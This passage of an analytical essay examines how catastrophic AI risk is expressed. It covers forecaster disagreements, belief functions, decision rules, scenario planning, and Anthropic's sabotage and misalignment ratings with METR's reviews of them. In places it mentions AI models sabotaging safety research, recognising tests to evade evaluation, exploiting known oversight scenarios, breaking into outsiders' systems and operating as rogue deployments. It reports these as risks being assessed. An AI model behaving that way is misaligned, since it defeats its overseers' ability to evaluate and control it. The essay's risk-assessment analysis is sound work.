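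Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scores hardly reveal who is good at judging rare events, so a track record is weak grounds for trusting a forecaster who has neither data nor theory. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

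That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent disasters and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that was only about 1 in 23,000. Asking about many rare events can expose large exaggerations. But it can't show that someone who judges shipwrecks and bank failures well also judges AI takeover well, which is the more serious part of the objection.

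Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that existing estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

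### The number left in the decision

A decision depends on a judgment of probability even when nobody states one. Friedman and colleagues point out that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is probable enough for the benefits to outweigh the downsides. The same is true of a decision to do nothing. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1%, a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk is 1% or lower.

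Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident if the risk is so hard to estimate. They propose that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security, but it doesn't help governments decide whether to adopt an expensive measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

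Numbers don't guarantee a shared understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They therefore ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence with their figures, which would be good practice even for forecasters who reject the rest of their argument.

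### When experts differ by a factor of 250

Informed people disagreed widely in a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 AI-risk sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe (a broader category than extinction) from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned expert put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

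The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. In the Institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter of the estimates were 0.25% or lower and a quarter were 12% or higher.

With a gap this wide, a government should not treat any one of these figures as the risk. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the decision to take it depends on which average the government uses.

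Words would have hidden the disagreement, because both 0.1% and 25% are "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. A minister who heard that two groups of experts both considered an AI catastrophe "unlikely" would think they agreed, although they would give opposite advice about a precaution worth taking only if the risk is above 1%.

The numbers also helped the researchers find where the two groups disagreed. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Both also saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. They differed greatly on speed. The median concerned expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

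The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The choice of reference class did much to determine their answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that imprecise terms may account for part of the gap between the two groups, and that a single probability does not show how much of it reflects ignorance.

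### How forecasters have done on AI

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of them, including four about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
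| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Both had been too hopeful about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the AI error did not come from a general pessimism about technology. The four AI results shouldn't count as four separate mistakes, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress could explain them all. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

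More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress in his own forecasts.

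Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who used these estimates should trust forecasting specialists over AI experts. The experts have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than the specialists, but this doesn't make their estimates of catastrophe more reliable. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk, so an official can't use forecasting records to choose between 0.12% and 20%. The pace of progress is also only part of the dispute, since the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century.

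Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. These ratings measure importance, and a technology can be as important as agriculture without being a catastrophe. The panel's next survey, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked directly about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity, which is a much clearer event than "doom".

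Numerical forecasts are also becoming easier to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions. An AI forecaster could answer thousands of questions about rare events, enough to show whether it consistently overestimates their probability. Its estimate for AI takeover would still depend on the untested assumption that its skill on those questions carries over to this one.

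## What if no single probability can be defended?

An assessor may find that 1% and 10% fit the evidence about an AI catastrophe equally well. Reporting either figure alone would overstate what is known, while reporting "we don't know" would give an official no information to act on. Risk analysts have developed several alternatives. An assessor can give a range of probabilities, give a single probability with a rating of the evidence behind it, or state separately how much evidence there is for and against the event.

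### Ranges of probability

Some assessors already give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* lets the agency's experts choose several terms from its probability table if a single term would overstate what they know. An expert who chooses all nine terms gives a range of 0–100%. For AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks each expert for a best guess and an interval for every quantity in a model of how harm could occur.

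The drawback of a range is that the assessor has two numbers to defend. Someone who cannot explain why a probability is 3% and not 4% may find it just as hard to explain why a range stops at 10% and not 15%. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) found that assessors need a lot of training to think this way, and that many don't see what they gain from it.

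They recommend ranges mainly when the evidence comes as a range. Suppose experts agree that a stolen AI model has a 10% chance of leading to a major attack if the thieves are skilled and a 1% chance if they are not, but cannot agree on how skilled the thieves would be. The experts can still agree on a range of 1% to 10%, and an official can see that information about the thieves' skill would narrow it.

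### Rating the knowledge behind a probability

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, favours reporting a probability together with the strength of the knowledge behind it. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, he applies this to food, which counts as safe only if harm is improbable enough and the knowledge supporting that judgement is strong enough. A regulator would then need one threshold for probability and another for knowledge. The second is needed because, according to *Out of sight but still in mind*, it is unwise to disregard a disaster because of its low probability if that probability rests on little knowledge.

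Flage and colleagues call knowledge weak if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The assumptions greatly simplify reality.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- Nobody understands the process well enough to model it reliably.

Knowledge is rated strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models predict well. Otherwise, it is rated medium.

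*Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) shows that two people could apply these criteria to the same evidence and reach different ratings. If the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models are poor, one assessor could rate the evidence "weak" because two of the conditions for that rating hold, while another could rate it "medium" because the evidence is mixed.

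Flage and Aven responded by rating the four aspects separately and using the lowest as the overall rating. This removes that ambiguity but produces some odd results. Of the 81 possible combinations, 65 count as weak and only one as strong. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that an analyst with strong data, strong assumptions and agreement among experts would get a "strong" rating without using any model, but adding a crude model as an extra check would lower it to "weak".

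An overall rating would also be "weak" for almost every catastrophic AI risk, so it would hardly help an official compare them. Publishing the four ratings separately would be more informative, showing, for example, that assessors have real cases of AI-assisted hacking to study but none of AI takeover.

Omitting ratings of how strong the experts' knowledge is can also mislead readers. In *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, Taarup (2025) examined an official Danish report on threats ranging from extreme weather to nuclear accidents. Experts on weather could draw on many recent events, while experts on terrorism and solar storms had to speculate more. The report did not rate the strength of their knowledge, so organisations that used it for planning could not easily tell which assessments were more speculative.

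Some analysts move a risk up one category when the knowledge behind it is rated medium or weak. This is cautious, but weak evidence does not show that a risk is higher than estimated. The adjustment also prevents readers from distinguishing a serious risk that experts understand from a moderate one that they don't.

Flage and colleagues' most useful suggestion may be to test the assumptions one at a time. An engineer who assumed that a gas leak would ignite immediately can recalculate the expected deaths for a delay of 30 seconds. AI assessors can do the same with the assumption that a model does not recognise tests, and an official can learn more from the two resulting figures than from the word "medium". In the earlier example, the probability that a model was dangerous despite passing the test rose from 4.3% to 7.2% if half of the dangerous models recognised the test.

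### Belief and Plausibility

In a May 2026 brief, Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed another approach. It uses *belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Belief* in a claim is the weight of the evidence for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

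Suppose only three faces of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could have stars too. Someone who wants a single probability could answer 1/3 by assuming that the same proportion of hidden faces as visible ones have stars. Assuming instead that each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not gives 5/12, or about 42%.

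Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, Belief in his guilt is 0.8 but Belief in his innocence is 0, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that Mustard is innocent.

Lohn describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1, one each for evidence in favour, evidence against and ignorance. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%, and both count the rest as evidence against it. Their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 0.03 for agreement that there will be a catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement that there won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between the experts.

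*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because there is no ignorance. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility rises to 0.32.

The result changes completely if the experts have no evidence against catastrophe and simply don't know about the rest. Their views are then [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], which do not conflict. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so Belief is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1 under both rules. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance:

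| Treatment of the experts' remaining weight | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

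An analyst who knows only that the experts said "15%" and "20%" cannot tell which row applies. Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions are useful even to someone who never does the calculations.

The 0.042 from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's estimate because the rule treats both estimates as independent evidence against a catastrophe. That makes sense if both experts started from 50%. But if both started from 1% and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of about 81%.

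Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Ten experts who each held the view [0.15, 0, 0.85] would produce a combined Belief of 0.80, even if they had all read the same paper. For experts who interpret the same evidence, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which works roughly like an average and would leave those ten at 0.15. Logarithmic pooling is usually the better choice for AI risk, because experts rarely have independent evidence about it.

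### Converting Belief back to a probability

To get a probability from the three numbers, Lohn divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out ignorance. For the view [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Belief and Plausibility, the lower and upper bounds on the probability, are 0.001 and 0.997, so they barely restrict the answer.

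Each conversion relies on an assumption about what the expert doesn't know. Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the 0.4% already available, while the equal split assumes even odds for the unknown part. When so little is known, the assumption determines almost the entire result. Lohn's formula also fails when all the evidence is on one side. An expert with the view [0.15, 0, 0.85] would get a probability of 100% despite admitting to knowing very little.

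Lohn uses the formula to show that the sceptical and concerned forecasters could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their estimates differed by a factor of 250. The view [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Splitting the ignorance equally instead gives 25% and 50%, which differ by only a factor of 2. Lohn concludes from the two groups' arguments that their Beliefs probably did differ.

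An assessor who chooses Belief and Plausibility because no single probability is defensible shouldn't convert them to one without stating the assumption used. Plausibility can also mislead when reported alone. In the view [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997, but "no catastrophe" has a Plausibility of 0.999 because so much is unknown. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may motivate stronger policies, but a figure this high means little more than that catastrophe can't be ruled out.

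Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words, but many readers would probably take "a Plausibility of 0.32" to mean a 32% chance.

### Zadeh's and Pearl's objections

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and gives it a Belief of 1, although both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance.

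Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the doctors' certainty causes the problem. Each gave the other's diagnosis a weight of zero, and if both were right to do so, only the tumour would remain. If an analyst trusts each doctor 90% and counts the other 10% as ignorance, the rule gives the tumour about 0.01 and the other two diagnoses about 0.47 each. But a method must be used carefully if a small change in trust can move its result for the tumour from 100% to 1%. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes that such problems have led to a large body of research on managing conflicting evidence.

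The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a deeper criticism in 1990. Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. Pearl argued that updating Beliefs with new information can therefore produce results that no sensible person should act on.

A puzzle about three prisoners shows how Dempster's rule can give an unreasonable answer. One of the three, chosen at random, will be executed, so prisoner A's chance is 1/3. A guard who knows the choice tells A the name of another prisoner who will be spared. If A does not know how the guard would choose a name when both of the others will be spared, Dempster's rule raises A's Belief in being executed to 1/2, whichever name A hears. But if either answer would lead A to 1/2, A should have believed 1/2 before asking. Ordinary probability gives a range from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard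 chooses, and 1/3 if the guard chooses at random.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining evidence can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl also complained that the methods for combining the evidence could not use that richness. Both positions support using belief functions to record what experts know and don't know, without relying on the combined score.

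### Does a decision need one number?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian statistics the natural framework for AI risk because an assessor can start from expert judgement and revise the estimate after each new evaluation. Flage and colleagues report that some Bayesians go further and hold that "probability is perfect", so only the methods for obtaining probabilities from people need improvement.

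Bayesians can also show how much evidence supports a probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested writing 1/2 for a process that nobody has observed and 100/200 for an ordinary coin. By the usual updating formula, a single head would raise the first estimate to 2/3 but the second only to 101/201.

For those who favor a single probability, the strongest objection to the alternatives is that a decision needs one number. If a precaution costs 7 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 billion, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 7%. An official who receives a range of 1% to 10% must still either buy the precaution or not, and so must act as if the probability is above or below 7%.

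Decision theorists reply that there are rules for choosing without a single probability. *Maxmin* selects the option whose worst average result within the range is least bad. Doing nothing could cost up to 10 billion dollars on average and the precaution costs 7 billion, so maxmin favours the precaution. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose average cost could exceed the other's by the least. The precaution costs 6 billion more than doing nothing if the probability is 1%, while doing nothing costs 3 billion more than the precaution if it is 10%, so minimax regret favours doing nothing.

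A Bayesian can correctly object that the official has still chosen a probability, since in this example maxmin gives the same decision as a probability of 10%, and minimax regret the same as 5.5%. But it matters who makes that choice. Flage and colleagues accept that one number may be enough when the assessor also makes the decision. An expert who gives a government a single number from the range, however, can settle how cautious to be before any official has considered it.

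The official needs a special rule only if the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile falls between 1% and 10%. A precaution that costs $500 million is worthwhile at every probability in that range, and one that costs $15 billion is not worthwhile at any of them.

Very wide ranges are less helpful. With a range from 0.1% to 99.7%, an official following maxmin would spend up to $99.7 billion to prevent a loss of $100 billion. Maxmin would offer little guidance if the precaution could itself cause a disaster with an equally unknown probability, for example by giving a less careful developer the lead.

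Probability still dominates in practice. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, searched about 370 publications and found that analysts value probabilistic methods because others can check them. Belief functions, by contrast, have no universal calibration standards, and their inputs depend heavily on expert judgement. But Kutej and Rass also warn that precise probabilities can look misleadingly objective when knowledge is poor. In such cases, Flage and colleagues advise keeping a single probability, describing the knowledge behind it, and adding a range only if the evidence supports one.

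### Risks that nobody has listed

An assessor can't give a probability, a range or a Belief for an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. To move events out of the last group, it proposes that one team write a detailed scenario and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how probable it is and how much damage it would do. An agency would then publish the scenario with the estimates, and the process would start again.

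This resembles the IPCC's storyline about collapsing ice sheets, but includes a probability. One of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios describes a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it. The scenario also helps officials see where they could intervene, such as when the terrorist sends requests to the model or gets access to a laboratory.

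The American government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. It asked mainly about losses, not about how probable the attack was, so it is a precedent for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the proposal.

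Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the expected loss. If a disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $100 billion, leaving it out lowers the estimate of the expected yearly loss by $100 million. Their model assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. It does not show that underwriters can judge the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster better than other experts can.

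Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is a sensible safeguard, because a frightening story does not have to lead to a high probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect that underwriters would give some of the worst scenarios a probability close to zero. But a scenario's probability depends on how specific it is. A radioactive bomb at a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost impossible, while one somewhere in the country over ten years is much more likely. Underwriters need to know which of these they are estimating, and the agency must make sure that scenarios do not overlap before adding up their probabilities.

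Scenario writers may also favour dramatic or familiar disasters. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* argues that extreme outcomes often come from knock-on effects that nobody knows about beforehand, which are hard to write into a scenario. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system could learn which scenarios its overseers have prepared for and do something else. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

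However many scenarios analysts study, they cannot tell how much risk comes from scenarios they haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave that risk out of their estimate and warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about it. An agency that adds up the risks from twenty scenarios should therefore present the sum as the risk from those twenty, not as the total risk from AI.

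## How do AI companies and their reviewers word catastrophic risk?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models in words, and its published reports show how one rating changed over time. The first report in the series was a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding flaws in code. They rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4.

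In the full version of the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that it gave no probability of catastrophe because its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise one. That is a good reason not to publish a figure like 0.3%, but people who disagree can still publish their lowest and highest estimates.

The wording also varies slightly within the pilot report, where the risk is "not completely negligible" in the summary and "not negligible" in the introduction. A reader could take the first phrase to mean the risk is almost too small to bother with, and the second to mean it is large enough to matter.

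The pilot was otherwise unusually clear. Anthropic named the event, the model and the date of its evidence, and gave four reasons for the rating: Opus 4's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these weakened. It extended the rating to Opus 4.1 but not to two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Separately from the rating, Anthropic said it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals.

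The pilot set no limit on acceptable risk. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was within a limit set in advance. An official could learn that Anthropic thought the risk was very low, but not how high it would have to be before the company considered it unacceptable.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic again called the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it rated a newer model's risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The comparison was helpful, but it exposed a weakness of rating risks in words. A risk could grow tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and still be called "very low".

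In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". The company said its arguments still supported "very low" but that it had become more uncertain overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the first three cases of its models breaking into outsiders' systems. Anthropic again cited "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" in its safety report for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

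The two ratings assess slightly different things. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered "sabotage", which the August edition replaced with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The models also changed, and the August assessment dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2", which seemed more powerful and which Anthropic did not plan to release. A reader who compares "very low" with "low" therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from stronger models, from the new definition of the threat, or from uncertainty.

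Anthropic also had to make its February rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons less favourable, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content.

The February rating was too low even before staff found the gap, because it relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. With the wording "The risk is very low if the classifier works as intended," readers would have known what to check. British officials made a similar mistake when they called beef safe without mentioning the offal ban.

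### Greater risk or greater doubt?

Anthropic seems to confuse likelihood with confidence in its explanation for raising the misalignment rating. If the arguments still supported "very low" but the company trusted them less, it could have kept the rating and reported lower confidence. But doubt about an argument can also be a sound reason to raise a probability, especially one close to zero, which can rise much further than it can fall.

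Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are not. An assessor who is 95% sure that they are sound should put the overall risk at about 0.35%. If incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the overall risk roughly triples, to about 1.1%, even though the risk implied by the arguments is still 0.1%. A precaution that is worth taking only when the risk is above 1% would then become worth taking.

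This differs from moving a risk up a category just because the evidence is weak. Under Dethier's test, an assessor should change the likelihood only if the direction of the error is reasonably clear. It was clear enough here because the incidents showed that models could do real damage during tests without anyone noticing at the time. That was a reason to raise the estimate of risk, not just to widen its range.

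Anthropic's decision to raise the rating was therefore defensible, but its wording may lead some readers to count the uncertainty twice. They may see "low", read that the company has become more uncertain, and raise their estimate of the risk, though Anthropic had already allowed for the uncertainty. Sherman Kent worried about the same kind of double counting when analysts wrote "we believe it likely".

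The company also gave a "low" rating to the risk that AI will speed up research enough to cause a catastrophe, but it said separately that it was less confident than in previous reports, according to a news story carried by Webull. The document's other "low" rating included the extra doubt in the rating itself.

### Combining "unlikely" with "somewhat unlikely"

The missing numbers matter more when a conclusion depends on several judgements. In August, Anthropic argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that was hidden and pervasive (affecting their behaviour generally, not only in certain situations). Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each led the company to call such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble and the way it had trained the current models each led the company to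 call it "somewhat unlikely".

"Somewhat unlikely" is not in the American, British, IPCC or EFSA lexicons. Suppose it means 35% and "unlikely" means 20%, and that an assessor would have put the probability at 50% without the four arguments. If the arguments are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four draw on the same evidence, the probability is still around 20%.

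The truth is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came partly from the same kinds of tests, so if a model can recognise those tests, more than one argument becomes weaker.

Anthropic also thought it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from this sort of misalignment. If that means 65%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is about 0.6% if the arguments are independent and 7% if they fully overlap. The chance of catastrophe would be smaller, because such a model might never attempt one or might be unable to cause one. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both figures, which differ by a factor of more than ten, and an outsider cannot tell which is closer to what its staff had in mind.

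### Accepting a rating but not the argument

METR has reviewed many of these ratings, and its opinion of the arguments has usually been lower than its opinion of the conclusions.

| Anthropic's rating | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Sabotage, 2025: very low but not negligible | Agreed, with doubts about some arguments and evidence |
| Sabotage, February 2026: very low but not negligible | Broadly agreed, with doubts about the reasoning and the alignment tests |
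| Automated research, February 2026: very low | The report did not adequately support this |
| Misalignment, August 2026: low | Agreed, but thought the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August 2026: low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

The doubts about the alignment tests were partly about whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report because Anthropic rewrote parts of it during the review. Anthropic also rewrote parts of the February assessment of automated research while METR was reviewing it. In its updated review, METR still found "significant issues" with the rigour of the assessment's argument, which by then depended largely on a small staff survey.

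A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. An engineer may find that a builder miscalculated a footbridge's strength but still agree that the bridge is safe, because only one person crosses at a time. That reason no longer applies if a crowd crosses, whereas a correct calculation would have shown how many people the bridge could hold.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the July models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This criticism concerns a hazard, and it is compatible with a low risk rating because a model can have bad goals and still pose little risk of catastrophe if it is not capable enough to cause one.

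The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If that doubt is justified, the company's verdict was only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the risk is low before reading the report. If the company would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is not, the report should raise the reviewer's certainty only to about 93%. The reviewer would agree with the company almost entirely because of what the reviewer already believed.

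Arguments that rely on a model's limited ability also need replacing as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By June 2026, the question was whether Mythos 5 could automate projects lasting several weeks.

METR (2026) answered that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate advanced research projects of that length "fully and reliably". METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results, so it relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the company.

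METR's wording comes close to what American intelligence rules require of analysts. METR stated the likelihood and the limits of its evidence in separate sentences and said what would reduce its uncertainty. But it did not give a number for "likely", and the event has a high threshold, since a model that could not "fully and reliably" automate such a project might still do most of the work.

Two organisations can also give the same risk rating but disagree about what to do. Anthropic said in August that its models did not meet its threshold for extra safeguards against automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous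 report, so readers comparing the company's verdicts over time need to check whether the threshold has changed as well as the model.

### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have generally rated what a model can do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy revised in April 2025, labels dangerous capabilities "High" or "Critical". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's policy sets danger thresholds called "critical capability levels".

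OpenAI's label "High" describes a hazard, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. One model could deserve both labels if it was able to give substantial help with making weapons but its developer reliably blocked dangerous requests. A minister who read that OpenAI's model was "High" and Anthropic's was "low" might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's was more dangerous.

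Capability levels have a practical advantage because they are tied to actions. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached the "High" level for hacking, its policy required stricter safeguards. Calling a risk "low" has no particular consequence unless the company also says what it would do if the risk were "moderate". But a capability level does not show the public how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without specifying how small the remaining risk must be.

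In its safety reports, OpenAI has relied on much the same argument from current abilities about misalignment that persuaded METR about Anthropic's models. OpenAI has argued that its models cannot yet work autonomously for long enough to require the corresponding safeguards. It has not claimed that its monitoring would meet that requirement.

Outside reviewers can make companies easier to compare by asking all of them the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents inside a company operate without its permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers know which systems and safeguards it concerned, even though both have since changed.

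### What the EU accepts as an estimate

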